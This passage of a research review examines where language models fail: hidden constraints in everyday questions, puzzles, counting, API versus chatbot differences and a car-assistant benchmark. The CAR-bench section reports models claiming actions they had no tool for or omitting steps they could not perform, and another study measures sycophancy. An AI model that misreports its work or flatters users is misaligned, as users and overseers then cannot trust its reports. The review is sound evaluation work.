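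The more useful finding is that models sometimes notice a problem and carry on regardless. GLM-5.1, another Zhipu model, did so on 44.0% of the requests. Wu and colleagues report that it complied with 86.2% of requests after recognising the trap, but they exclude the 27.1% of all requests where it recognised the trap and refused. Including those lowers the figure to about 56%.

The researchers then took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked only about the relevant fact, without the task. The models identified the problem more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task had suppressed knowledge the models already had. That is plausible for these cases, because the models had already shown some awareness of the problem, but the result is much weaker evidence about the cases in which they never noticed it.

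Li and colleagues approached the same question by stating the constraint in the prompt. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 96.7%, while adding a clause of similar length and form without that information had no effect. So the model could usually apply the constraint when the prompt stated it, but had difficulty identifying it without help.

### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If models know about the constraint but overlook it, asking them to list what the goal requires might solve the problem. An earlier version of the paper by Li and colleagues reported gains from such an instruction on the 500-prompt test. For Llama 4 Scout, the share of prompts on which all ten answers were correct rose from 51.2% to 57.8%.

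The researchers later separated those results by type of prompt. Llama 4 Scout's overall gain came from prompts without the constraint, where its score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. Where the constraint applied, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both types, so its gain looked real.

In the paired scenarios, however, the same prompt barely changed GPT-5.4's answers when the constraint applied, and made the model follow the constraint about five percentage points more often when it did not apply. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models, and the only gain that remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons was a 0.04 rise in DeepSeek R1's selectivity. A more pointed prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, cut R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. R1 then often answered as if the constraint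 applied when it did not.

Wu and colleagues report larger gains. All three of their prompts, which told models to check whether a request was feasible or warned that it might not be, helped both of the models they tested. But every request in their benchmark is impossible, so a model could also improve by flagging requests indiscriminately. Adding similar but feasible requests would show whether the models had become better at judging feasibility.

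Models used as graders can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 about the constraint and had it mark answers from the paired scenarios. In scenarios where the constraint no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, it agreed with their scoring program every time. This supports the critics who blame some apparent failures on the marking.

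### Models released since the question went viral

Danilevsky told IBM that the car wash example would no longer fool chatbots because "It's been learned", but at least one later model still got it wrong. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll that put the question to several models, GPT-5.5 chose walking, while Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, two months after the question spread. The page has no date and each model voted only once, so the poll shows that GPT-5.5 could fail but not how often.

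GPT-5.2 was never right in Opper's February test, but it correctly answered "drive" in another Opper poll. That is not good evidence that the model had changed. The one correct answer could be luck, since a model that is right 25% of the time has about a 6% chance of being wrong ten times in a row. The test and the poll may also have used different instructions or settings.

In a third Opper poll, Sonar Pro changed its answer from walking to driving after a debate with other models, and its explanation referred to web sources that describe the question as an "AI test". This suggests that search tools can also make a famous question less useful as a test, because a chatbot can find the answer online even if it was not in the training data.

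There seem to be no published results on this question for models released since September 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI says Astra is better than earlier models at filling gaps in instructions. Paired scenarios would test that claim directly, but the original question would not, because it has been public for most of the year.

### A test on new scenarios

To settle the matter, researchers would need to test several generations of models on new pairs of scenarios that no developer has seen. The older models' results would show whether the new pairs are harder than the published ones. If later models improved only on the published pairs, that would favour the sceptics, while improvement on both sets would favour the optimists.

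Mistakes are currently concentrated in presence constraints, so users who know this can watch for them. If later models made fewer mistakes but spread them across all five types, that would fit the view that errors become harder to predict.

Such a test would need new human participants and many more presence scenarios than the 16 that Li and colleagues used. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, repeating a scenario adds little information. GPT-5.4's 47% on those 16 therefore has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 would take around 100 scenarios.

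## Whether step-by-step reasoning cures counting and puzzle failures

The car wash tests did not establish how much models benefit from reasoning for longer. Other researchers have varied the amount of reasoning on counting and similar tasks, with very different results. Models that write out their reasoning now solve many puzzles that earlier models failed, but reasoning has hardly changed how many identical letters in a row a typical model can count.

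### Why writing steps down helps

Written steps help with long multiplication because a model can do only a limited amount of work for each token. The text passes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Suppose a key is in the first of four boxes and the question lists ten swaps between boxes. The effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the key, and a longer list doesn't give the model more layers. If the model writes "the key is now in box 3" after the first swap, it can read that back and has only the next swap to work out.

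Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. They calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, but a model may have learned to do much less than its bound allows.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that shallow models fail at tasks that need too many unwritten steps. Models can fail even when a task has only two steps. For example, to name the mother of a song's singer, a model must first identify the singer. Llama 2 models reliably recalled this kind of linking fact but often failed to use it in the second step.

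Extra computing time alone is not enough to fix these failures. Some researchers have inserted filler tokens to give a model more to process before it answers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that these tokens are the same whatever the model has worked out, so all the extra computation happens within one pass. The paper also argues that some tasks, such as sorting messages into categories, need only one pass, so a reasoning model's extra tokens don't help with them.

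### Answers without written reasoning

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested how far ahead models can plan without writing anything down. The models ranged from small ones trained from scratch to full-sized language models, and none saw the intermediate steps in training. They found deeper strategies than earlier research had suggested, but fell well short of small models that other researchers had trained on easy and hard examples together. Those small models planned at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in a single pass. The limit therefore seems to come partly from training, not only from the number of layers.

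In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model, to output all 81 digits of a Sudoku solution with no reasoning. Each version of the model learned from 1,000 puzzles with a certain number of blank cells and then attempted 256 new puzzles of the same kind.

| Blank cells | Correct on a single try |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 84.1% |
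| 16 | 55.9% |
| 32 | 8.7% |
| 45–64, in hard puzzles | 0.0% |

The first four rows use puzzles made by blanking cells at random, which are fairly easy. The last row uses Sudoku-Extreme, whose puzzles require long chains of deduction. On these hard puzzles, over half of the model's final outputs weren't even a single string of 81 digits. A larger model with more training would probably do better.

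Davis and colleagues' own model has about a thousandth as many parameters, but it solved 96.5% of the hard puzzles after training on the same number of puzzles. It doesn't write out its reasoning either. It keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell, runs its layers over the grid 16 times, then crosses out digits. When it is stuck, it guesses, and it starts again if the guess leads to a contradiction. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 48% when the model ran its layers only once before each round of crossing out. Hard Sudoku therefore seems to require repeated passes and somewhere to keep partial results, and written reasoning is one way for a language model to get both.

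### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether reasoning models could keep this up as puzzles got longer. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge in small steps:

- Tower of Hanoi: moving a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one
- Checker Jumping: swapping two sets of checkers in a row that has one empty space
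- River Crossing: ferrying actors and their agents across a river, without leaving an actor near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there
- Blocks World: rearranging stacks of blocks into a given order

A simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and sometimes better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

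The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author. He later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained errors, but two of its objections were serious: the full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi exceeds a model's output limit, and some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, getting everyone across is impossible, so a model that correctly said so would still have scored zero.

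The first objection explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi result. A tower of n discs needs at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. If each move takes about ten tokens, the list for fifteen discs needs over 300,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed Claude and DeepSeek-R1. But both models' accuracy had already fallen to around zero by ten discs, where the list needs only about 10,000 tokens and would have fitted unless the model had used up the rest of the limit on reasoning.

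A small, constant error rate can also cause a sharp fall in the score, because the risk of a mistake accumulates over a long list of moves, as it does over the carries in a long sum. A model that makes one random mistake in every thousand moves would complete the seven-disc tower 88% of the time but the ten-disc tower only 36%. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to print the solution for fifteen discs, so they had the method but could not reliably carry it out move by move.

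Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they asked models for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, which avoids the output limit, the models still had trouble at around eight discs. On River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

These replies refute Apple's claim of a general collapse in reasoning, because the largest River Crossing puzzles were impossible and the longest lists of moves could not fit within the models' output limits. Apple did show, however, that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes on solvable puzzles well within those limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Newer models have since improved greatly on some puzzles.

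### Sudoku and mazes in April and October

In April 2026, Davis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 200 puzzles from each of three collections. The collections were Sudoku-Extreme, Snowflake Sudoku (a variant played on hexagons) and Maze-Hard, where the task is to draw a shortest path through a maze of 30 by 30 characters. None of the models solved any of the puzzles.

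In October the researchers tested three newer models on the first 50 puzzles of each collection:

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | Snowflake Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 26% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 26% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 12% | 96% |

The samples were different, but that can't account for much of the change on Sudoku-Extreme. A model that could solve 1.5% of such puzzles would have had about a 5% chance of solving none of 200. The Snowflake scores are not comparable because the researchers had replaced the program that generates those puzzles.

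The April result may still understate what the older models could do. Davis and colleagues report the October settings (high reasoning effort, up to 100,000 output tokens and up to an hour per puzzle) but not the April ones. Nine scores of exactly zero are surprising, especially because some of the April Snowflake puzzles contained extra clues. In a separate test with a much tighter output limit, reported in *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 solved 85% of six-by-six Sudokus. A short output limit or a low reasoning setting could have lowered the April scores, so better models may not account for all of the gain.

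Output limits also affected the October scores. Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of tokens on 14 of the 50 Sudoku puzzles, and six of GPT-6 Astra's attempts ended in a provider error. Excluding these cases, the models solved about 75% and 77%, but these figures overstate their ability because the puzzles they didn't finish were probably among the hardest. Most of the wrong answers they returned repeated a digit in a row, column or box, which breaks the rules of Sudoku. A user could easily detect this, and so could the model if it checked its answer.

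Many of the incorrect maze paths reached the goal but were longer than necessary. Each model also returned 16 to 18 malformed grids, almost always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30. A maze row contains many repeated symbols, so a model can lose track of how many it has written. The same difficulty occurs when a model only has to count identical items.

### How far models can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested counting by showing the model sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and asking it to return only the number of times the letter appeared. They started with one letter and added one at a time, asking once at each length, until the model was clearly wrong more often than right.

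The first wrong answer is a poor measure of a model's limit, because it is usually an isolated slip. Suppose a model counts correctly at every length up to 40 except 17, and wrongly at every length from 41 to 60 except 50. Its counting capacity is 40. To find this point, the researchers divide the results at each possible length k and calculate how well a high success rate before the division and a low one after it fit the answers:

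ℓ(k) = c<sub>1</sub> ln p<sub>1</sub> + (k − c<sub>1</sub>) ln(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + c<sub>2</sub> ln p<sub>2</sub> + (n − k − c<sub>2</sub>) ln(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)

Here n is the number of lengths tested, c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of correct answers before and after the division, and p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the corresponding shares of correct answers. The capacity is the k that gives the highest value, provided p<sub>1</sub> is above one half and p<sub>2</sub> is below it. The researchers accept the division only if two success rates fit clearly better than one.

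One study tested 205 models, many of them both with and without reasoning. Every model whose limit it could determine eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the models could accept far longer texts. The median was 35 for the four models from 2023 and 56 for those from 2026. Over the same period, the median amount of text a model could accept grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million.

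Accuracy falls abruptly. A typical model with a capacity of 300 goes from mostly right to mostly wrong over about 30 items. The wrong answers also follow patterns. Past its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 short, even when it had to write the number in words. It usually had the last digit right, so it had dropped a whole hundred while counting the rest correctly.

The form of the sequence affects how far a model can count, but usually less than the choice of model does. Claude Sonnet 5 could count letters up to 89 when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 kinds of sequence, differences between models accounted for about three quarters of the variation. The number of tokens per item explained very little, so tokenization, the usual explanation for miscounted letters in words, does not apply here.

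### Reasoning on and off

Dai and Fan could confirm for 77 models that reasoning was on in one test and off in the other. The median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
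| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 version | 36 | 121 (with a higher output limit) |

Repeating the same test can change the result by 20% to 30%, so small differences in the table mean little. But the drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5, released in the same year, is much too large to come from this variation. It is a clear exception to the idea that each generation removes more of its predecessor's failures.

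Although the median change was zero, some models changed a lot. Several DeepSeek models could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning but 70 or more with it. Sixteen of the 77 models had run out of output tokens while reasoning, so the researchers gave them four times as many. The median change then rose from zero to one item. Ten of the sixteen still had no clear counting limit, because most of them reached the higher token limit too.

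### Why notes don't help with identical items

Dai and Fan argue that a written note helps only if the model can match it to a place in the text. When counting items in a shopping list, a model can write "apples 1, pears 2, bread 3" and use the word "bread" to find its place. In a row of 200 identical letters, it can write "37", but that doesn't tell it where to continue, because it would have to count from the beginning to find the 37th letter again.

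If this is right, reasoning should help much more when each step has a recognisable place in the text. The researchers tested this with four objects and a list of swaps, much like the key in the boxes. Reasoning improved 12 of 13 models, which could follow a median of 4.6 times as many swaps as they could without it. Their counting capacity rose by only 7%. Claude Sonnet 5, which lost count after 89 letters, could follow a chain of about 300 links in which each word pointed to another.

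The models' written reasoning also supports the explanation. Dai and Fan, with some help from a language model, classified 697 reasoning texts that had led to wrong counts. In 247, the model wrote out its own copy of the sequence or a numbered list, then reported where the copy or list ended. One model listed numbers up to 1,000 before noting that it still had to count the actual sequence. In another 140, the model kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens.

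In most of the 697 texts, the final answer did not follow from the visible reasoning. This could happen even when the answer was correct, as when one model abandoned its count at 93 and then wrote that it would "settle on 198". Some companies show only a summary of the reasoning, so these texts are an incomplete record of what the model did.

However, the explanation may be too strong. Claude Sonnet 5 could copy the sequence exactly up to 448 items, five times as many as it could count, so it might be able to count further by numbering each letter as it copies. If so, the missing landmarks make counting harder but not impossible, and reasoning training could still teach models a better method. Gemini 3.7 Flash had less room for improvement, because its copies failed at 420 items and its counts at 352.

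### The count inside the model

Dai and Fan also tested whether six open-weight models had lost the count completely. They fitted a simple formula that estimates the count from a model's internal activity. Within each model's capacity, the estimate from an early layer matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time. Past it, the early-layer estimate still rose as the sequence got longer, but the last-layer estimate fell. The models therefore had some information about the length but did not turn it into a correct answer.

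An estimate like this can pick up information that the model does not use, so the researchers also changed the activity directly. Altering the estimated count at the end of the question had almost no effect on the answer. They then replaced the activity for the last eight to twelve letters of one sequence with the activity from another. In 10 of 13 cases with gpt-oss-20b, the model continued counting from the other sequence's total. This happened less often in two larger models, in 9 of 20 cases and 7 of 18.

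With the same replacement, Gemma 4 26B sometimes placed the swapped objects where the other list of swaps would have left them. When the researchers let it reason first, it reread the list and corrected the change in 38 of 39 cases, but a row of identical letters has nothing comparable to reread.

These experiments cover only a few open-weight models, and the object test covers just one. The large comparison of reasoning used medium reasoning effort, so more effort might help, and it included neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Opus 5.5. Counting identical letters is also an artificial task. Across 24 models, those with a higher counting capacity could handle longer tasks in METR's tests, even after allowing for general ability. But the researchers found this by comparing counting with 66 benchmarks, and they do not claim that models need to be good at counting to perform well.

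### What a code tool would change

Dai and Fan switched off all tools except in the copying test, where a tool recorded the model's copy but could not run code. The capacities they measured therefore do not apply to a chatbot that can run code, since a program could count thousands of letters exactly.

But a model that has to copy the sequence into the program may leave out some letters or repeat others. Gemini 3.7 Flash tended to drop whole blocks, leaving its copies 50 to 200 items short, while Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added hundreds. The program would then give an exact count of the wrong sequence, and the user would have little reason to doubt it. A tool that reads the sequence directly from the user's message or file avoids this problem.

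### Grids and pictures

Belotti and colleagues found that models often fail at counting in a grid too, although this should be easier because a model can write down a total for each row. They tested 23 models on tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, including counting the zeros in a picture of a table with 150 zeros and ones. The models were right 27.2% of the time on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 17 of its 20 attempts correct (85%).

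The researchers allowed only 2,048 output tokens, including reasoning, which is fewer than 14 for each cell of the table. They counted any answer that went over the limit as wrong. The low average therefore shows that models fail when they have to count from a picture using so few tokens, but not that they would fail with more. The models may also have misread the digits.

In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) allowed models much more reasoning, but found that setting them to reason for longer barely helped. Their 85 questions about realistic pictures include counting separate fields in an aerial photograph and following a tangled rope. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the models tested, with 10.6% at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%.

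This result has a different explanation from the one for identical letters. A person can follow the rope by looking back and checking each crossing. A model can write down its estimated position, but this doesn't help if it has misread a crossing. Kelly and colleagues similarly found that extra reasoning helped less with visual perception than with text.

Tools helped more than reasoning did. Coding agents, which can write and run programs to analyse a picture, scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues report that the programs were unreliable on realistic pictures and that the agents often failed to detect mistakes. Each task had only five questions, so the scores for individual tasks are very uncertain, but the overall gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance.

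### Tests that would separate the causes

The best evidence for Dai and Fan's explanation compares counting with different tasks, such as tracking objects. A closer comparison would have a model count 300 identical letters, first on their own and then with a different word beside each. Only the second list would let the model tie its running total to a place in the text. If reasoning helped greatly with the second list but not with the first, that would strongly support the explanation. If it helped with neither, the main difficulty would be the length of the list.

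Each model would need to try both lists without reasoning, with reasoning and with a code tool. The tool should come in two versions, one that reads the original list and one that reads the model's copy of it. A model that succeeds only with the first version can choose the right program but can't copy the data accurately.

For grids, researchers could give a model the same table as text and as a picture, with enough tokens to write a total for every row. Errors that appear only with the picture would suggest a problem with perception. For Sudoku and mazes, they could run the April and October models on the same puzzles with the same limits to see how much of the improvement came from the models.

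## Whether deployed chatbots behave like the models that were tested

Most of the tests described so far used an API, often with no system prompt and every tool switched off. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a browser can't recreate those conditions, so a model that fails a question through the API might answer it correctly in the product, or the other way round.

### The same questions in a browser and through an API

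*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in a browser with the closest matching API models. Between March and May 2026, the researchers gave both groups the same questions, drawn from six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and three tests of social bias, obscure facts and flattery.

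They asked each question five times, each time in a new chat window with memory and personalisation off. They also switched off tools in ChatGPT and Claude and told Gemini not to search the web. They sent each question through the browser and the API within seconds of each other, so an update between the two could not explain a difference in the answers.

In the table, agreement is the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong.

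| Version | Accuracy, API | Accuracy, browser | Agreement, API | Agreement, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 85.7% | 83.3% | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88.9% | 84.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.8% | 76.1% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7% | 84.1% | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 90.4% | 86.1% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
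| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 90.6% | 88.7% | 96.8% | 95.2% |

All seven did worse in the browser, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. A gap of this size can mean several times as many errors when a model is nearly perfect. On the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 98.3% through the API and 93.3% in the browser, or about one wrong answer in 60 compared with one in 15.

Among the reasoning tests, the largest difference was on WinoGrande, where a model has to work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the browser.

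The flattery test accounts for much of the average gap. It presents a personal conflict twice, the second time with the blame reversed, and a model fails if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of these pairs through the API but 44.2% in the browser. Across the other eight tests, the average gap was about 2.4 points.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 2.5 points higher in the browser than through the API on BBQ, the test of social bias. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on BBQ and found that it scored 2.8 points lower in the browser, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in, while Wang and colleagues used business accounts, and the two teams drew different samples of questions.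 Either could have changed the result.

In long conversations with users showing signs of delusion, whether the API or the chat interface did worse depended on the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the older ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. The gap was smaller for ChatGPT-5, which did worse in the chat interface.

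Some differences between browser and API answers are normal variation between runs. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared the clinical points that GPT-5.3 added when answering health questions. ChatGPT's browser answers and the API's answers shared about 62% of these points, only slightly less than repeated answers from the same source did.

### Trying to reproduce the browser results

Wang and colleagues then changed the API settings to try to close the gap. They first added system prompts that people had circulated online as the companies' own. This made the API almost as inconsistent as the browser, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date.

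Changing the randomness of the answers had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had one in one of eight comparisons. But the researchers varied these settings on only two of the nine tests. WinoGrande was not one of them, so a lower reasoning setting in ChatGPT could still explain GPT-5.4's poor result on that test.

The study shows that the API scores overestimated how well these products did on most of the tests. It doesn't show that the product makes an identical model worse, because the companies may also run a different version of the model in the browser under the same name, and outsiders can't check this.

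### Fast modes and automatic routing

Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate in the browser than through the API, and the choice of reasoning mode made more difference there. Through the API, the low and high reasoning settings had almost the same average accuracy, 90.4% and 90.6%. In the browser, the corresponding Fast and Thinking modes scored 86.1% and 88.7%, a gap that a developer comparing only the API settings would miss. On obscure facts, Fast mode scored almost ten points lower than the low setting did through the API.

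ChatGPT sometimes uses automatic routing, in which software rather than the user chooses the model that answers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that routing happened "on a per-message basis" (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT could send a question that needed more thought to a reasoning model, and OpenAI had begun testing a similar switch for emotional or sensitive subjects. Two answers in the same conversation could therefore come from different models.

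On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped routing questions to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. According to the release note quoted by Gizmodo, they would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* described Instant as the fastest and cheapest model in its series and reported that the change affected hundreds of millions of people. TechRadar later described a setting, on by default, that still let ChatGPT choose between Instant and Thinking based on the question's difficulty.

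A question can look easy and still need the slower mode. The car wash question is short and nontechnical, so a router that estimates difficulty from the wording could easily send it to the fast model. This routing can matter, since Grok-4.1 did far better in Opper's test with reasoning than without it.

The default model also kept changing. GPT-5.3 Instant was the default for logged-out visitors when Encarnación and colleagues ran their test. GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it in May 2026, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reported that Luna would become the default for all users, but OpenAI's help page says it is the default only for Free and Go users. Someone who used free ChatGPT for the year after December 2025 would have had at least four default models.

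### One instruction in a short and a long prompt

Two small studies suggest how much a product's system prompt can matter. Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, built a job interview coaching application and noticed that it answered the car wash question correctly when other chatbots did not. For *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo tested parts of the application's prompt separately on Claude Sonnet 4.5, including a template that has the model write out the situation, task, action and result. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo tested the template on Sonnet 4.6, both by itself and inside the application's current prompt of more than 60 lines.

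| Model | System prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and template | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, template and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Role and template | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Template inside the interview prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
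| Sonnet 4.6 | Template inside the interview prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

The template's effect on Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be chance. Its size is less certain, because 17 correct answers out of 20 are consistent with a true success rate from about 62% to 97%. Jo attributes the difference between 17 and 19 correct answers to the added facts, but it could easily be chance.

The template may have helped by leading the model to state the task correctly. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

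The long prompt may have undone this by making the model answer first. It includes the instruction "Lead with specifics", and in a separate manual trial the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the template and concluded that the user had to drive. But the long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and limited the length of its answers. Jo did not test these changes separately, so any of them could have caused the failures.

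The follow-up also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so the newer model might have answered correctly without the template. Both studies used one question, one company's models and no extended reasoning. Neither included a version in which walking is correct, which matters because Li and colleagues found that some prompts make models apply a hidden constraint when there is none. Other researchers would need to repeat the experiment with paired questions and models from several companies before anyone could rely on the percentages.

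### Search, code and out-of-date answers

A language model has no clock, and its training data stops at a fixed date. If neither the system prompt nor a tool supplies the current date, the model has to infer the year from that data, which may be a year or more old. It can then get the year wrong, miscalculate someone's age or describe an old event as current.

In early 2026, Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reported that several chatbots had told users that Pope Francis's health was improving, although he had died on 21 April 2025. The chatbots corrected themselves only after users pointed this out. The report omits the models' names and whether search was on, so it is only anecdotal evidence.

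A search would have corrected the mistake, but the model has to run one, and a question about the pope's health contains no sign that he has died since the training data ended. Giving the model today's date helps it get the year right but provides no information about what has happened in the meantime.

Search can also make answers worse. Encarnación and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions about social bias and safety, three times in each of four conditions:

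| | API, no search | Browser, no search | API, search | Browser, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on BBQ (bias) | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| BBQ questions with inconsistent answers | 13.1% | 14.7% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench questions with inconsistent answers | 6.4% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in every comparison. On SafetyBench, it lowered the API's score below the browser's. The questions were multiple-choice and usually didn't require current information, so search had little to add and could introduce misleading text. Search would probably have helped on questions about recent events.

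The browser and API answers also cited mostly different sources. Only 4% of the cited web pages appeared in both answers to the same question, so a developer who checks the API's sources learns little about the ones ChatGPT users see.

Code execution also reduces arithmetic errors without eliminating them. Gemini 2.5 Pro still made some in Bie and colleagues' addition tests. A built-in calculator prevents these errors only when the model uses it correctly.

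### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The more tools a product has, the more choices the model has to get right. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested this with a simulated voice assistant for cars. Models could use 58 tools, such as route planning and climate control, and had to obey 19 rules, such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof.

The benchmark has 100 ordinary tasks, 90 that are impossible because the researchers removed a tool or some information, and 50 with an ambiguous request. For the ambiguous ones, the model has to look up the missing detail, such as a saved preference, or, if it can't find it, ask the user. Each model attempted every task three times. The table gives the share of tasks it completed at least once and the share it completed all three times.

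| Model | Ordinary: once / every time | Impossible: once / every time | Ambiguous: once / every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 93% / 80% | 71% / 48% | 68% / 46% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 88% / 66% | 82% / 60% | 68% / 36% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 85% / 61% | 81% / 57% | 70% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 80% / 59% | 75% / 41% | 52% / 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 62% / 48% | 52% / 32% | 34% / 22% |

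An impossible task counts as completed when the model admits that it can't be done. GPT-4.1, an older model without reasoning, often claimed to have taken an action it had no tool for. GPT-5 more often failed to mention a step it couldn't perform.

GPT-5 attempted each of the 50 ambiguous tasks three times. It succeeded every time on 18 tasks, never on 16 and sometimes on the other 16. If it had a 46% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 10% of them, but it did so on 36%, so some tasks were much harder for it than others.

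About 90% of GPT-5's failures on ambiguous tasks happened because it acted before gathering the necessary information. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more consistent on ordinary and impossible tasks but not on ambiguous ones. With or without reasoning, it succeeded every time on 22% of the ambiguous tasks.

The results partly reflect mistakes by the simulated user, which was another language model. Kirmayr and colleagues checked five runs of GPT-5 by hand and found that these mistakes alone lowered its score for succeeding every time by 6 to 9 points, depending on the type of task. This is a serious flaw, but it is too small to explain why GPT-5 completed nearly twice as many ambiguous tasks at least once as it completed every time.

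Speed also limits which model a company can use. GPT-5 took about 23 seconds for each step, compared with about one second for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning. A voice assistant can't keep a driver waiting 23 seconds at each step, so the product may not use the best-scoring model.

### Changes over time

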